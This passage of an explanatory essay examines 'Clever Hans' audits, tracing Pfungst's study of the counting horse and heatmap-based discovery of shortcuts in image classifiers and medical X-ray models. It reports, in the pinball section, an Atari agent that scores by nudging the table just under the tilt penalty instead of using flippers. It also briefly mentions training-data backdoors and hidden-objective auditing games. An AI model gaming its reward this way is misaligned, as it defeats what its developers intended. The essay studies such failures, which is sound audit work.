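# Detecting a suspected cue and discovering a mechanism in Clever Hans audits

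## The horse, the heatmap and the steps of an audit

A Clever Hans audit checks whether a machine-learning model gets right answers for the wrong reason. For example, a model may label photographs of horses correctly because a photographer's tag in the corner appears mostly on horse photographs. Such a model does badly once the tags are gone. Auditors often look for this fault with a heatmap, a picture that shows which parts of the input contributed most to the model's output. Popular accounts tend to credit the heatmap with the discovery. Whether it deserves the credit depends on what the auditors already suspected and what else they did to check.

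Researchers now study a related problem in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A *hidden objective* is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour without its users' or developers' knowledge. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with such a goal and others try to find it.

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in 1904. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) described the experiments that explained the feat, most of which he conducted himself. The book separates several steps that later retellings combine, and the same steps recur in audits of machines.

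### Hans and his questioners

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years instructing him. The horse answered by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. He seemed to add fractions, read German, tell the time and name the notes of a chord. An ordinary circus trick was unlikely, because von Osten took no fee and strangers got correct answers when he was away.

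People still suspected a cue. Some pointed to von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, his eyes, or the hand he put into a pocket full of carrots. Others proposed tone of voice, smell, body heat, magnetism or thought waves. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men reported finding no tricks, and no unintentional signs of the kinds then familiar. One of them, the Berlin psychologist Carl Stumpf, still thought an unfamiliar sign possible, because psychologists knew that mental states cause small involuntary bodily changes. He had in mind something like a faint whisper through the nose rather than a movement, and could not believe that a horse would see what the circus manager in the group had missed.

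Stumpf's own investigation ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, with Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst first tested only whether Hans could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. He alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner did know, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or sulking.

| Task | Questioner did not know the answer | Questioner knew the answer |
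|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals from cards | 49 trials, 8% right | 42 trials, 98% right |
| Finding a written word | 12 trials, none right | 14 trials, all right |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 31 trials, 3 right | 31 trials, 29 right |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 trials, none right | 8 trials, all right |

In the adding test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Such a design can easily fail, as a calendar test showed. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing by, happened to know those four.

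Hans needed somebody who knew the answer. To find out which sense he used, the investigators put blinders on him. The questioner first stood out of view, then stepped forward and repeated the problem with the blinders still on, which ruled out the possibility that the blinders merely upset the horse. In 102 tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 cases in which he certainly could not see the questioner (6 per cent) and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. The remaining 11 cases were doubtful because Hans strained so hard to look round.

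An earlier set of tests with smaller blinders had given much less clear results. In 39 of the 108 tests, it was doubtful whether Hans could see the questioner, and he got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as not seeing. On that count, Hans succeeded about half the time without seeing the questioner, and so seemed to need no visual sign. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* misreports the 89 and 6 per cent as the results for a questioner who did and did not know the answer, but they come from the tests with blinders.

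None of this showed what the signal was. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head slightly upward, and Hans drew back his foot. Pfungst later estimated that the jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre, and von Osten did not know he was making it.

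Pfungst then set out what had to be true if these movements were the signal. They had to accompany von Osten's successes, appear in everyone else who got right answers, and be missing or mistimed in those who failed. Holding them back on purpose had to make the horse fail, and making them on purpose had to produce any answer the questioner chose.

Pfungst also had to show that the jerk came before the horse's reaction. One observer watched the questioner and another the horse, each with a stopwatch that read to a fifth of a second. With Pfungst as questioner, the jerk came first in 92 to 100 per cent of the tests, depending on the observer. The results with von Osten, whose movements were harder to see, were poor at first. In Stumpf's first series of eight tests, every jerk was recorded after the reaction. After practice, all three observers recorded the expected order more often than the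 reverse, but Stumpf's figures were 48 per cent against 22, with ties making up the rest. The timings are middling supporting evidence, and Pfungst did not base his argument on them.

Pfungst based his conclusion on his control of the horse. His book is clear that he could steer Hans at will, though later retellings differ on this point. Hans did nothing while Pfungst stood upright, whatever he said, but began to tap in 29 of 30 tests when Pfungst lowered his head a little. Told to tap 13, Hans went on to 20 if Pfungst stayed bent until then. Asked for three plus four, he tapped 14 if the signal to stop came at 14. With small numbers, deliberate signals produced no errors. Rival cues, including the hand in the carrot pocket, failed the same kind of test. Pfungst did find it hard to suppress his own involuntary movements, and he wrote that this had not become any easier since his work with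 the horse. A reader could mistake this for an admission that he never had the horse under control.

People other than von Osten also gave the signal. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number, and stopping when he thought he saw the sign. All but two of them made the same kind of movement, and none worked out what he was looking for.

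Pfungst's investigation left open how Hans processed the signal. Stumpf wrote in his introduction that the question had become one of "mechanism", but he meant what passed between questioner and horse. An ophthalmologist, Rudolf Berlin, had proposed that irregularities in the horse's lens lengthen the path of a moving image across the retina and so make small movements easier to see. Pfungst and an oculist looked for this effect in nine living horses and in the eyes of two dead ones, and did not find it. Pfungst then considered the fine structure of the horse's retina, some unknown power of the eye, and the brain, and offered all of these as hypotheses. He concluded that Hans had formed a "simple association" between sign and reaction, which describes what the horse had learned but not how its eye and brain carried it out.

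### Classifiers, shortcuts and heatmaps

Most Clever Hans audits examine a *classifier*, a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each label on a list, such as "horse" or "car". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the program, called its *weights*, by adjusting them over thousands of labelled examples until the scores fit the labels. The developers then measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of the training.

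A *cue*, in what follows, is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the data but has no proper connection with the task. A *shortcut* is a model's reliance on a cue in place of what its developers meant the task to require. Test accuracy often fails to expose a shortcut, because the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and carry the same cues. Von Osten's courtyard had a similar defect, as long as the people who put questions to Hans knew the answers. (The parallel is not perfect. Hans took his signal from the examiner, whereas a classifier's cue sits in the picture itself.)

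Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name Clever Hans to this problem, using the example of a classifier that relied on a source tag in horse photographs. They used an *attribution method*, which scores each part of an input for its share in a model's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the scores drawn as colours over the picture make a *heatmap*. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but nobody has one. Pixel scores are a reduced form of explanation, and an analyst can compute them without understanding any single neuron.

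### How layer-wise relevance propagation assigns its scores

The attribution method in that work is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which applies to neural networks, among other models. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the result to the next layer. LRP works backwards from the output, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

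Two rules define it. The first is a conservation rule. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$, then the scores must add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The second rule governs each step back. Let $j$ be a neuron with score $R_j$, and let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution that neuron $i$ in the layer below made to it, in the simplest case the activity of $i$ times the weight between them. Then

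$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}} R_j$$

Each neuron divides its score among the neurons below in proportion to what it received from each, and each lower neuron adds up its shares from all the neurons it feeds. The fractions for any one neuron $j$ sum to 1, so each step preserves the total score, and the conservation rule follows.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. Input A has the value 1 and the weight 3, so it contributes 3. Input B has the value 10 and the weight 0.5, so it contributes 5. The neuron outputs their sum, 8, unchanged. Then $R_A = 3/8 \times 8 = 3$ and $R_B = 5/8 \times 8 = 5$, which add up to 8. If the same neuron were inside a larger network and received a score of 16 from the layer above, A would get 6 and B would get 10.

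An older family of methods, sensitivity analysis, instead measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Here that depends only on the weights. A small change in A changes the output by three times as much, and a small change in B changes it by half as much. So sensitivity analysis ranks A first and LRP ranks B first, for the same neuron and the same input. Neither ranking is wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that LRP accounts for the value of the output, while sensitivity analysis accounts for its local variation.

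An input can also have a high score even when removing it would not change the output. Suppose a neuron's output is capped at 1 and two inputs each contribute 1. The total is 2, the output is 1, and LRP gives each input a score of 0.5. If an experimenter sets either input to zero, the other still brings the total to 1, so the output does not change.

### Four claims and three jobs

Four claims separate a heatmap from a full account of a model, and each is harder to establish than the one before it. The tagged horse photographs illustrate them below.

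1. The heatmap shows high scores in a region, say the lower left corner.
2. Somebody names the cue in that region: the tag, and not the grass behind it or the edge of the frame.
3. The output depends on the cue: it changes when an experimenter removes the tag or adds one.
4. Somebody can state the mechanism, that is, the internal parts and steps by which the model detects the tag and turns it into the answer "horse".

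LRP scores pixels but doesn't identify what they depict, so a person has to interpret the highlighted corner as a tag, and two people may interpret it differently. Showing that the model depends on the tag requires an *intervention*, which is a deliberate change to the input, the training data or the network's internal state, made to see whether the output changes. The intervention may be too crude to isolate the tag. For example, cutting off the whole corner also removes the grass, so a drop in the score for "horse" would only show dependence on the corner. Finding the mechanism requires work inside the network, because even conclusive evidence that a model depends on a cue doesn't explain how it uses that cue.

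The claims about Hans were not established in this order. Testing him with blinders was already an intervention, and it proved that his answers depended on a region, the questioner's visible body, before anyone could say what in that region mattered. Pfungst then named the cue and proved that Hans depended on it by giving the signals deliberately, but he did not prove the fourth claim.

It also helps to ask whether a piece of evidence suggested the hypothesis, corroborated it or confirmed it. *Corroboration* here means evidence that fits a hypothesis and makes it more probable without settling it. Pfungst came to suspect the head jerk by watching von Osten. Stopwatch timings corroborated the hypothesis by showing that the jerk came before the horse's reaction, though some other sign given at the same moment could still have been the cue. Pfungst confirmed the hypothesis when he made the horse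 tap 20 in answer to a request for 13.

A heatmap can do either of the first two jobs, depending on what the analyst knew beforehand. If the analyst already suspected the tag, it was a *suspected cue*, and a bright corner supports the suspicion. If nobody had named the tag until they saw the bright corner, it was an *unsuspected cue*, and the hypothesis came from the heatmap. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it alone which job it did. The analyst still needs an intervention to confirm the hypothesis.

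### Three questions for every case

To tell whether an audit detected a suspected cue or discovered an unsuspected one, we need a record of who named the cue and when. The record for Hans is good. Many people suspected some kind of cue, and several named wrong ones. Stumpf leaned towards sound, and Pfungst named the head movement only after tests with blinders had suggested that the cue was visual. A published case about a classifier may not include such a chronology, and then we can't decide how to assign the credit.

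A heatmap that fits a suspected shortcut is evidence for it only if that heatmap is more likely to come from a model that uses the cue than from one that does not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model uses a tag in the corner of an image, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose too that the heatmap would highlight that corner 90 per cent of the time if the model uses the tag and 30 per cent of the time if it does not, perhaps because sharp lettering attracts high scores anyway. A highlighted corner then multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3, which raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. If the corner were highlighted 90 per cent of the time in both cases, the odds would not change.

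The 30 per cent in this example is the rate of *false alarms*, explanations that point to a cue the model does not use. Nobody knows that rate for a model in ordinary use, because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. Experimenters therefore put a *planted cue* into the training data, so that they know the right answer to the audit. Such experiments can test whether heatmaps track what a model has learned. On this second question, the stopwatch test on Hans at least passes in principle, because its result could have contradicted Pfungst, and in Stumpf's first series with von Osten it did.

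*Would a simpler check have found it?* Without computing attribution scores, an auditor can count how often a tag goes with each label, crop the pictures, or try the classifier on photographs from another source. If one of these checks would have exposed the shortcut, the heatmap may still have saved time, but the case does not show that anyone needed it. The simple check on Hans was to ask him a question whose answer the questioner did not know. Pfungst and Carl Georg Schillings, a zoologist who had been exhibiting the horse, ran such tests in September 1904, before the main investigation began, and the results led Schillings to give up his belief that Hans could think. Those tests could not show what the horse was responding to. Stumpf wrote that without Pfungst the inquiry might have shown that Hans depended on visual stimuli in general, but would never have gained the detail.

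## Shortcuts found in image benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared collection of labelled examples that research groups use to compare their models. The tagged horse photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 9,963 photographs and twenty labels, including "horse", "boat", "aeroplane" and "person". Researchers had used it for about nine years before anyone reported the tag.

### The source tag on the horse pictures

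Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues reported this in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016). They wanted to measure how much two kinds of classifier rely on an object's surroundings, which people had speculated about at the benchmark's workshops. So they suspected that surroundings in general might matter, but nothing in the paper suggests they had a tag in mind.

One classifier was a *Fisher vector* model. It measures the pattern of edges in many small overlapping patches of a picture, compares each patch with 256 typical patches learned from the training pictures, and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. A weighted sum of those numbers gives the score for a label. The other was a neural network that had learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 labels, before the researchers trained it further on PASCAL pictures.

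The paper compares the two classifiers on two measures. *Average precision* measures how well a classifier ranks all the test pictures by their score for a label, and it is 100 if every picture with that label ranks above every picture without it. The *background ratio* is the average heatmap score of a pixel outside the box that annotators drew around the object, divided by the average heatmap score of a pixel inside it.

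| Label | Average precision, Fisher vector | Average precision, network | Background ratio, Fisher vector | Background ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Neither average precision nor the background ratio would have drawn attention to the horses. The classifiers were about one point apart in average precision. On the background ratio, "horse" ranked eighth of the twenty labels for the Fisher vector model, far behind "boat", where the heatmaps were brightest on the water. A small tag on a minority of the pictures adds little to an average over a whole label.

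For one picture of a horse, the network's heatmap was bright on the animal, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's score lay in the bottom left corner. The researchers then inspected the picture and saw a copyright tag there. They also averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of horse pictures, and the same corner was bright in the average. According to the paper, the heatmap came first and a person named the cue afterwards, which makes the tag an unsuspected cue. The 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues gives the same order of events. Both accounts come from the group that made the discovery, and I know of no reason to doubt them.

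A search of the collection, reported in the 2019 paper, found a similar tag at the bottom or bottom left of about 20 per cent of the pictures with horses. The tagged pictures come from a single horse-themed website.

### What the edits to the pictures established

In 2016 Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from one example picture. This completely changed the Fisher vector model's heatmap but hardly changed the network's. They wrote that the Fisher vector model's predictions would get considerably worse without tags, but did not give a number. They also did not try adding a tag to a picture of something else.

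The 2019 paper reports both edits. Erasing the tag from a horse picture stopped the model from recognising it as a horse. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow made the model detect a horse. The main text describes this as a change of prediction from "car" to "horse". According to the appendix, the model consists of twenty separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each label, and the edit changed the horse detector's output from no to yes. This is enough to show that the model depends on the tag, and the addition is especially convincing because nothing else in a car picture should suggest a horse.

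However, both results come from a handful of example pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report how many of the tagged horse pictures the model would miss without the tags, or how often pasting in a tag makes it wrongly predict "horse". The edits show that the model *can* depend on the tag, but not how much of its 80.45 average precision came from it.

The closest thing to a rate is the appendix's comparison of horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector model recognised a much larger share of the tagged pictures, while the network did about equally well on both. The comparison used unedited pictures, so the tagged ones could also differ in other ways, such as framing or pose.

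An example in the same appendix suggests that comparisons of this kind can mislead. Both classifiers did better on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, as they would if both used the hurdle as a cue, but the network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and the rider's knees and dark on the hurdle. The paper concludes that the network responded to the horse's pose in mid-jump, which tends to come with a hurdle. This conclusion still depends on the heatmaps, because it was not tested by editing the hurdles out. For the tag, the network is a partial control, because it should also have done better on the tagged pictures if they were simply easier.

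### Why this model used the tag

The authors also suggest why the Fisher vector model relied on the tag and the network did not. The Fisher vector model computes a list of numbers with one section for the whole picture and one for each of seven parts of it (three strips and four quarters). A mark that always sits near the bottom left therefore affects the same few sections every time, and training can give them large weights. The authors add that the 2007 training set is small and lacks variety, which makes accidental regularities more useful to a classifier. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, whose labels include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), so it started with features suited to horses.

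This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it. An obvious test would be to retrain the Fisher vector model without the division into parts and see whether the tag still matters. Another would be to paste the tag into a different corner. The appendix says that the division "might" have affected the horse label, but its closing remarks list the link among the paper's findings.

The two classifiers also differed in ways that the explanation leaves out. The Fisher vector model received pictures up to 480 pixels long. For the network, the researchers shrank the pictures to 256 pixels and used only the central 227-pixel square, so the tag was roughly half the size and may have been cropped at the edge. They also trained the Fisher vector model on the 2007 edition of the benchmark and the network on the 2012 edition. Any of these differences could have helped make the network insensitive to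 the tag. Of the four claims set out earlier, the case has a bright region, a named cue and evidence from a few pictures that the model depends on that cue, but the mechanism is a guess.

### Would anyone have found it without a heatmap?

Lapuschkin and colleagues claim that the tag "probably still would not have been" found without methods such as LRP, and take this as clear evidence that watching a model's behaviour does not work. The tag went unreported for a long time before 2016, which supports the first half of the claim. A check they ran themselves also supports it. When they compared the two classifiers' average precision on each label, "bird", "dog" and "sheep" stood out, but "horse" did not.

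The researchers also grouped the horse photographs by visual similarity, without heatmaps, and the tagged pictures did not form a separate group. But this test put the photographs at a disadvantage, because the researchers first shrank each one to a 20 by 20 grid, which nearly erases a line of small lettering. They shrank the heatmaps to the same grid by adding up the scores in each cell, so bright spots stayed bright.

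The tag was in plain sight, which counts against the claim. If one horse picture in five carries it, a person who looks at ten of them at random has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it at least once ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The authors acknowledge that a very attentive observer might have noticed it. But people who check photographs of horses tend to look at the horses, and an observer who did notice the tag would also have had to realise that it was rare on other pictures and that a classifier could exploit it.

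Testing the model on horse photographs from another source would probably have shown that it had a weakness, but not that it relied on the tag. The researchers would then have been where Pfungst was after his first tests on Hans, when he knew that the horse needed an informed questioner but not yet why. Training a classifier on the borders of the pictures alone might have led to the tag directly. There is no sign that anyone tried this, so nine years without a report is mainly evidence that people were not looking. The heatmap did lead to the discovery, but the stronger claim that nothing else would have is a guess about what other people would have done.

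### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Looking at heatmaps one by one takes a long time, and the person doing it may overlook things. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person has fewer to look at. It works on one label at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture with the label.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 by 20.
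3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it and look for groups with many links inside and few between them. This is called *spectral clustering*.
4. Use the *eigengap*, explained below, to judge how many separate groups there are.
5. Show the groups to a person, usually with a two-dimensional map in which similar heatmaps lie close together.

The third and fourth steps use a little linear algebra. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they do not. Put these numbers in a matrix $W$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries count each heatmap's links. The matrix

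$$L = D - W$$

has a useful property. For any list of numbers $v$, with one number for each heatmap,

$$v^{T} L v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps form two unlinked groups, we can assign 1 to every heatmap in one group and 0 to every heatmap in the other, and the sum is still zero. Each separate group therefore adds one zero to the eigenvalues of the matrix $L$.

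Take six heatmaps that form two triangles, with links inside each triangle and none between them. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. There are two zeros, then a jump, so there are two groups. Now add a single link between the triangles. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Strictly speaking there is now only one group, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two. That jump is the eigengap. Real heatmaps rarely separate cleanly, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. (The paper uses a rescaled version of $L$, which makes labels with different numbers of pictures comparable.)

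The researchers first tried SpRAy on the horse pictures, where they already knew about the tag. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles with other show-jumping equipment. The network's heatmaps formed one group. When the researchers ranked all twenty labels by how close their heatmaps came to splitting into separate groups, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector model. Finding the tag again was a successful check of the method against a known answer and does not count as a second discovery.

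The paper states that SpRAy summarizes the model's strategies "without any human interaction". That is true of the grouping, but the algorithm outputs only groups. People came up with the phrase "detect a source tag" after looking at the pictures in two of them. Elsewhere the paper calls the method semi-automated, which is more accurate because a person names the cue at the fifth step.

### Padding around the aeroplanes

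SpRAy did lead to a new discovery in the neural network, under the label "aeroplane". This had looked like the safest label in 2016 because its background ratio, 0.09, was the lowest of the twenty. The paper from that year concluded that such networks attend to the object and ignore its surroundings. The researchers had also looked through heatmaps for all twenty labels without noticing anything wrong.

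The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large jumps between them. On the two-dimensional map, a small group of heatmaps lay apart from the rest, and they were bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The researchers then recognised these edges as padding they had added themselves. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. In wide photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this padding created the cue, a smooth blue strip above and below the picture.

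They then tested the hypothesis much more thoroughly than they had tested the tag. They prepared every aeroplane picture in the test set in six ways and compared the average "aeroplane" score with the score under the original padding. Filling the padding strips with random noise lowered the score most, a single random colour lowered it less, and sky blue less still. Cropping the photograph to a square, which removes the need for padding, lowered the score more than sky blue did.

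Noise might lower the score simply because it makes a picture look strange. A second experiment helps address this objection, in which the researchers gave the same treatments to all the test pictures without an aeroplane, about 4,700 of them. Smooth strips of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, cropping and a mirror image of the photograph's edge lowered it. The strips also had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, which fits how people photograph aeroplanes in the sky.

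These tests supported the suspected cue but also changed its description, because the network did not need the particular strips that came from repeating border pixels. The authors conclude that it detects aeroplanes "in part" by uniform, sky-like areas at the top and bottom of the picture, which a real clear sky could also provide. They warn that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false detections of aeroplanes, but they did not test this. They report average changes in the score but not how many pictures changed from "no aeroplane" to "aeroplane".

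The padding is a better example of discovery than the tag in two respects. People had looked at heatmaps for the same network and missed it, so grouping the heatmaps clearly helped to find it. The test also covered the whole test set and included treatments that could have disproved the hypothesis. As with the tag, the network's internal steps remained unknown.

### The pinball player

The third case in the 2019 paper concerns a neural network that learned to play Atari's video game Video Pinball by trial and error. It scored better than human players without using the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. Instead, it nudged the table, but not enough to trigger the game's penalty for tilting. It guided the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to the top left, where it could score repeatedly.

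The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers discovered the nudging. In the main text, the heatmaps stopped showing the flippers as training went on, and the researchers then inspected the games and saw the nudging. In the appendix, they noticed the surprising play first and then used LRP to analyse it more closely. We therefore can't tell whether the heatmap suggested the hypothesis or corroborated it. Counting the buttons the program pressed should have shown that the flippers play no part, without any heatmap, though the researchers argue, perhaps rightly, that this is hard to notice by watching the games. They report no intervention, such as hiding the flippers on the screen to see whether the play changed.

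The pinball case also doesn't quite fit the pattern of the other two. The tag and the padding are image features that happen to correlate with a label, whereas nudging is a way of playing that the game rewards. The network did what it was trained to do, and the only objection is that people had expected it to play pinball in the usual way.

### Searching ImageNet

A researcher can compare the eigenvalues by eye for twenty labels, but ImageNet has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended SpRAy to deal with this in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They argue that the extension is needed because methods that measure the effect of a given feature work only for features somebody has already thought of, and inspecting single heatmaps depends on the viewer's perceptiveness and knowledge.

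Their main addition is a score that ranks the labels. They sort the heatmaps for a label into groups several times, with a different number of groups each time. For each sorting $C$ they compute a separability $R(C)$, which is high when the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. The score $\tau$ is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of all the sortings:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

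A high $\tau$ means that a label's heatmaps fall into very different kinds. People then examine the top-ranked labels. "Laptop" scored strikingly high because of a large group of almost identical pictures showing the same computer-drawn lid from the same angle.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 labels by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of a suspicious feature. Among the other labels, the score predicted little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring labels had such a feature. They admit that they judged what was suspicious by their own understanding of the pictures.

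They also tried the method on handwritten digits, where they could choose the cue. They trained ten networks, each time giving a distinctive colour to a fifth of the training images of one digit. Then they coloured all the test images to see how badly each network went wrong. For five digits, the network depended heavily on the colour and $\tau$ was high. For the digit 1, $\tau$ was high although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. For the digit 8, the network often mistook coloured digits for eights, yet $\tau$ was close to zero. A high $\tau$ is therefore a reason to investigate, though a low one is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut.

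Anders and colleagues tested whether a search that needs less computation could do the same job without heatmaps. The search looks for outliers in a network's internal activity. Other researchers had designed it to catch *backdoors*, marks that an attacker puts on deliberately mislabelled training pictures. It picked out the backdoor pictures perfectly, but did no better than chance when the same small grey patch appeared instead on a quarter of the correctly labelled aeroplane pictures. However, a network can recognise an aeroplane without the patch, so this one may never have learned to rely on it, in which case any method would have had little to detect.

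### What the ImageNet search found, and how much it mattered

The search produced at least ten candidate cues under eight labels. Pictures labelled "stole" (a kind of shawl) often show a mannequin's head, and some have rounded corners. Pictures of cartons have two different watermarks. Pictures of mountain bikes have a grey border and a watermark. One group of pictures labelled "swimming trunks" shows men's bare upper bodies.

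In that last example, two other groups of swimming-trunks pictures stood out from the rest even more clearly than the upper bodies, and both consisted of good pictures of swimming trunks. The scores don't show which groups are shortcuts and which are harmless, and Anders and colleagues conclude that the final decision still requires human judgement.

Some of the candidates are simple marks. The researchers copied each mark from one picture, pasted it onto every picture in a validation set with 100 labels, and measured how far the network's accuracy fell.

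| Label | Mark pasted onto all pictures | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces | Collapsed |
| Carton | Chinese characters in the centre | Fell clearly |
| Carton | Alibaba watermark, bottom right | Hardly changed |
| Stole | Rounded corners | Hardly changed |
| Garbage truck | Watermark, bottom left | Hardly changed |

The garbage-truck watermark is the most instructive case because it shows that a mark can be bright in many heatmaps and still have little influence on a network's accuracy. Before anyone edited a picture, it had the same kind of support as the horse tag, a distinct group of heatmaps that were all bright on the same watermark. Yet pasting it onto every picture reduced accuracy only a little, which Anders and colleagues call somewhat surprising. They suggest that the Alibaba watermark has little effect because it is small, appears under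 many labels, and often falls outside the part of the picture used in training.

The jigsaw result has the opposite difficulty. Outlines of puzzle pieces cover part of the picture, so some of the loss may come from hiding the content underneath. It is also debatable whether the outlines are a cue, since they are what make a picture look like a jigsaw puzzle. The authors count them as one because the same digital pattern recurs across pictures, but they acknowledge that for many of these pictures it is the only feature that defines the label.

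A mannequin's head is harder to paste into pictures because it appears in a different place and pose each time. For such cues, the researchers changed the network's internal activity instead. They found the direction in which activity differs between pictures with the head and pictures without it, and added that direction while the network processed pictures with all 100 labels. They rescaled the scores so that the largest for each picture was 1 or −1. At one middle layer, the average score for the correct label fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The network's answer therefore depends on something in that direction, but the researchers note that this does not prove it is exactly the mannequin's head. They judged that from heatmaps, which were partly bright on the shawl at that layer and almost entirely on the head at a deeper one.

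It is hard to tell how many of these cues were new. Anders and colleagues describe the mannequin's head, coloured plasters in a collection of skin photographs, and shirt collars in a collection of faces as "known (and in this paper discovered)", without saying which were already known. The paper then removes such cues from the networks, which is a further kind of intervention.

### Models trained without labels

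All the classifiers discussed so far learned from labelled examples. In *unsupervised learning*, a model learns from unlabelled examples, often to produce a general description of its inputs that other programs use. A shortcut may do more damage here because every program built on the model can inherit it. It may also be harder to notice because there is no label for the cue to correlate with.

An anomaly detector is a kind of unsupervised model that learns what normal examples look like and flags whatever departs from them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that every detector it studied gave right answers for wrong reasons in at least some cases, each in its own way. It compares heatmaps with annotations that mark the anomaly pixel by pixel. This method can cover a whole test set without a prior guess about the cue, but most collections lack the annotations it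 needs. It can show only that the heatmap scores lie in the wrong place, and it does not identify the cue there or prove that the detector depends on it. Combining several detectors reduced the effect and improved the results, which gives the diagnosis some indirect support.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used techniques that build on LRP and claim to show "for the first time" that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. The 2020 paper had already made that claim for anomaly detectors, which it called unsupervised, so the newer paper can be first only for other kinds of model. Its distinctive argument is that the effect in unsupervised models comes primarily from *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies of a learning procedure to prefer some solutions over others. In the horse pictures, by contrast, the fault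 began with the data, because a website had put its tag on them. If Kauffmann and colleagues are right, cleaning the data would not be enough, and an auditor who searches only for marks like the horse tag would miss much of the problem.

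## Shortcuts found in medical images

Hospitals differ in the patients they treat and in how they take, mark and store their images. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, anything in an X-ray that identifies the hospital also predicts pneumonia. Medical researchers have long known about this problem, which they call *confounding*, so most of their audits began with a suspected cue, or at least a suspected kind of cue. In contrast, nobody had identified the source tag on the horse photographs as a cue before the heatmap was made.

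### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays still works on images from a hospital it was not trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana.

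They measured performance by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random picture with the disease higher than a random picture without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on pictures from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai pictures and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH pictures, so a network that can tell which hospital a picture came from can score higher on the combined set than on either hospital alone.

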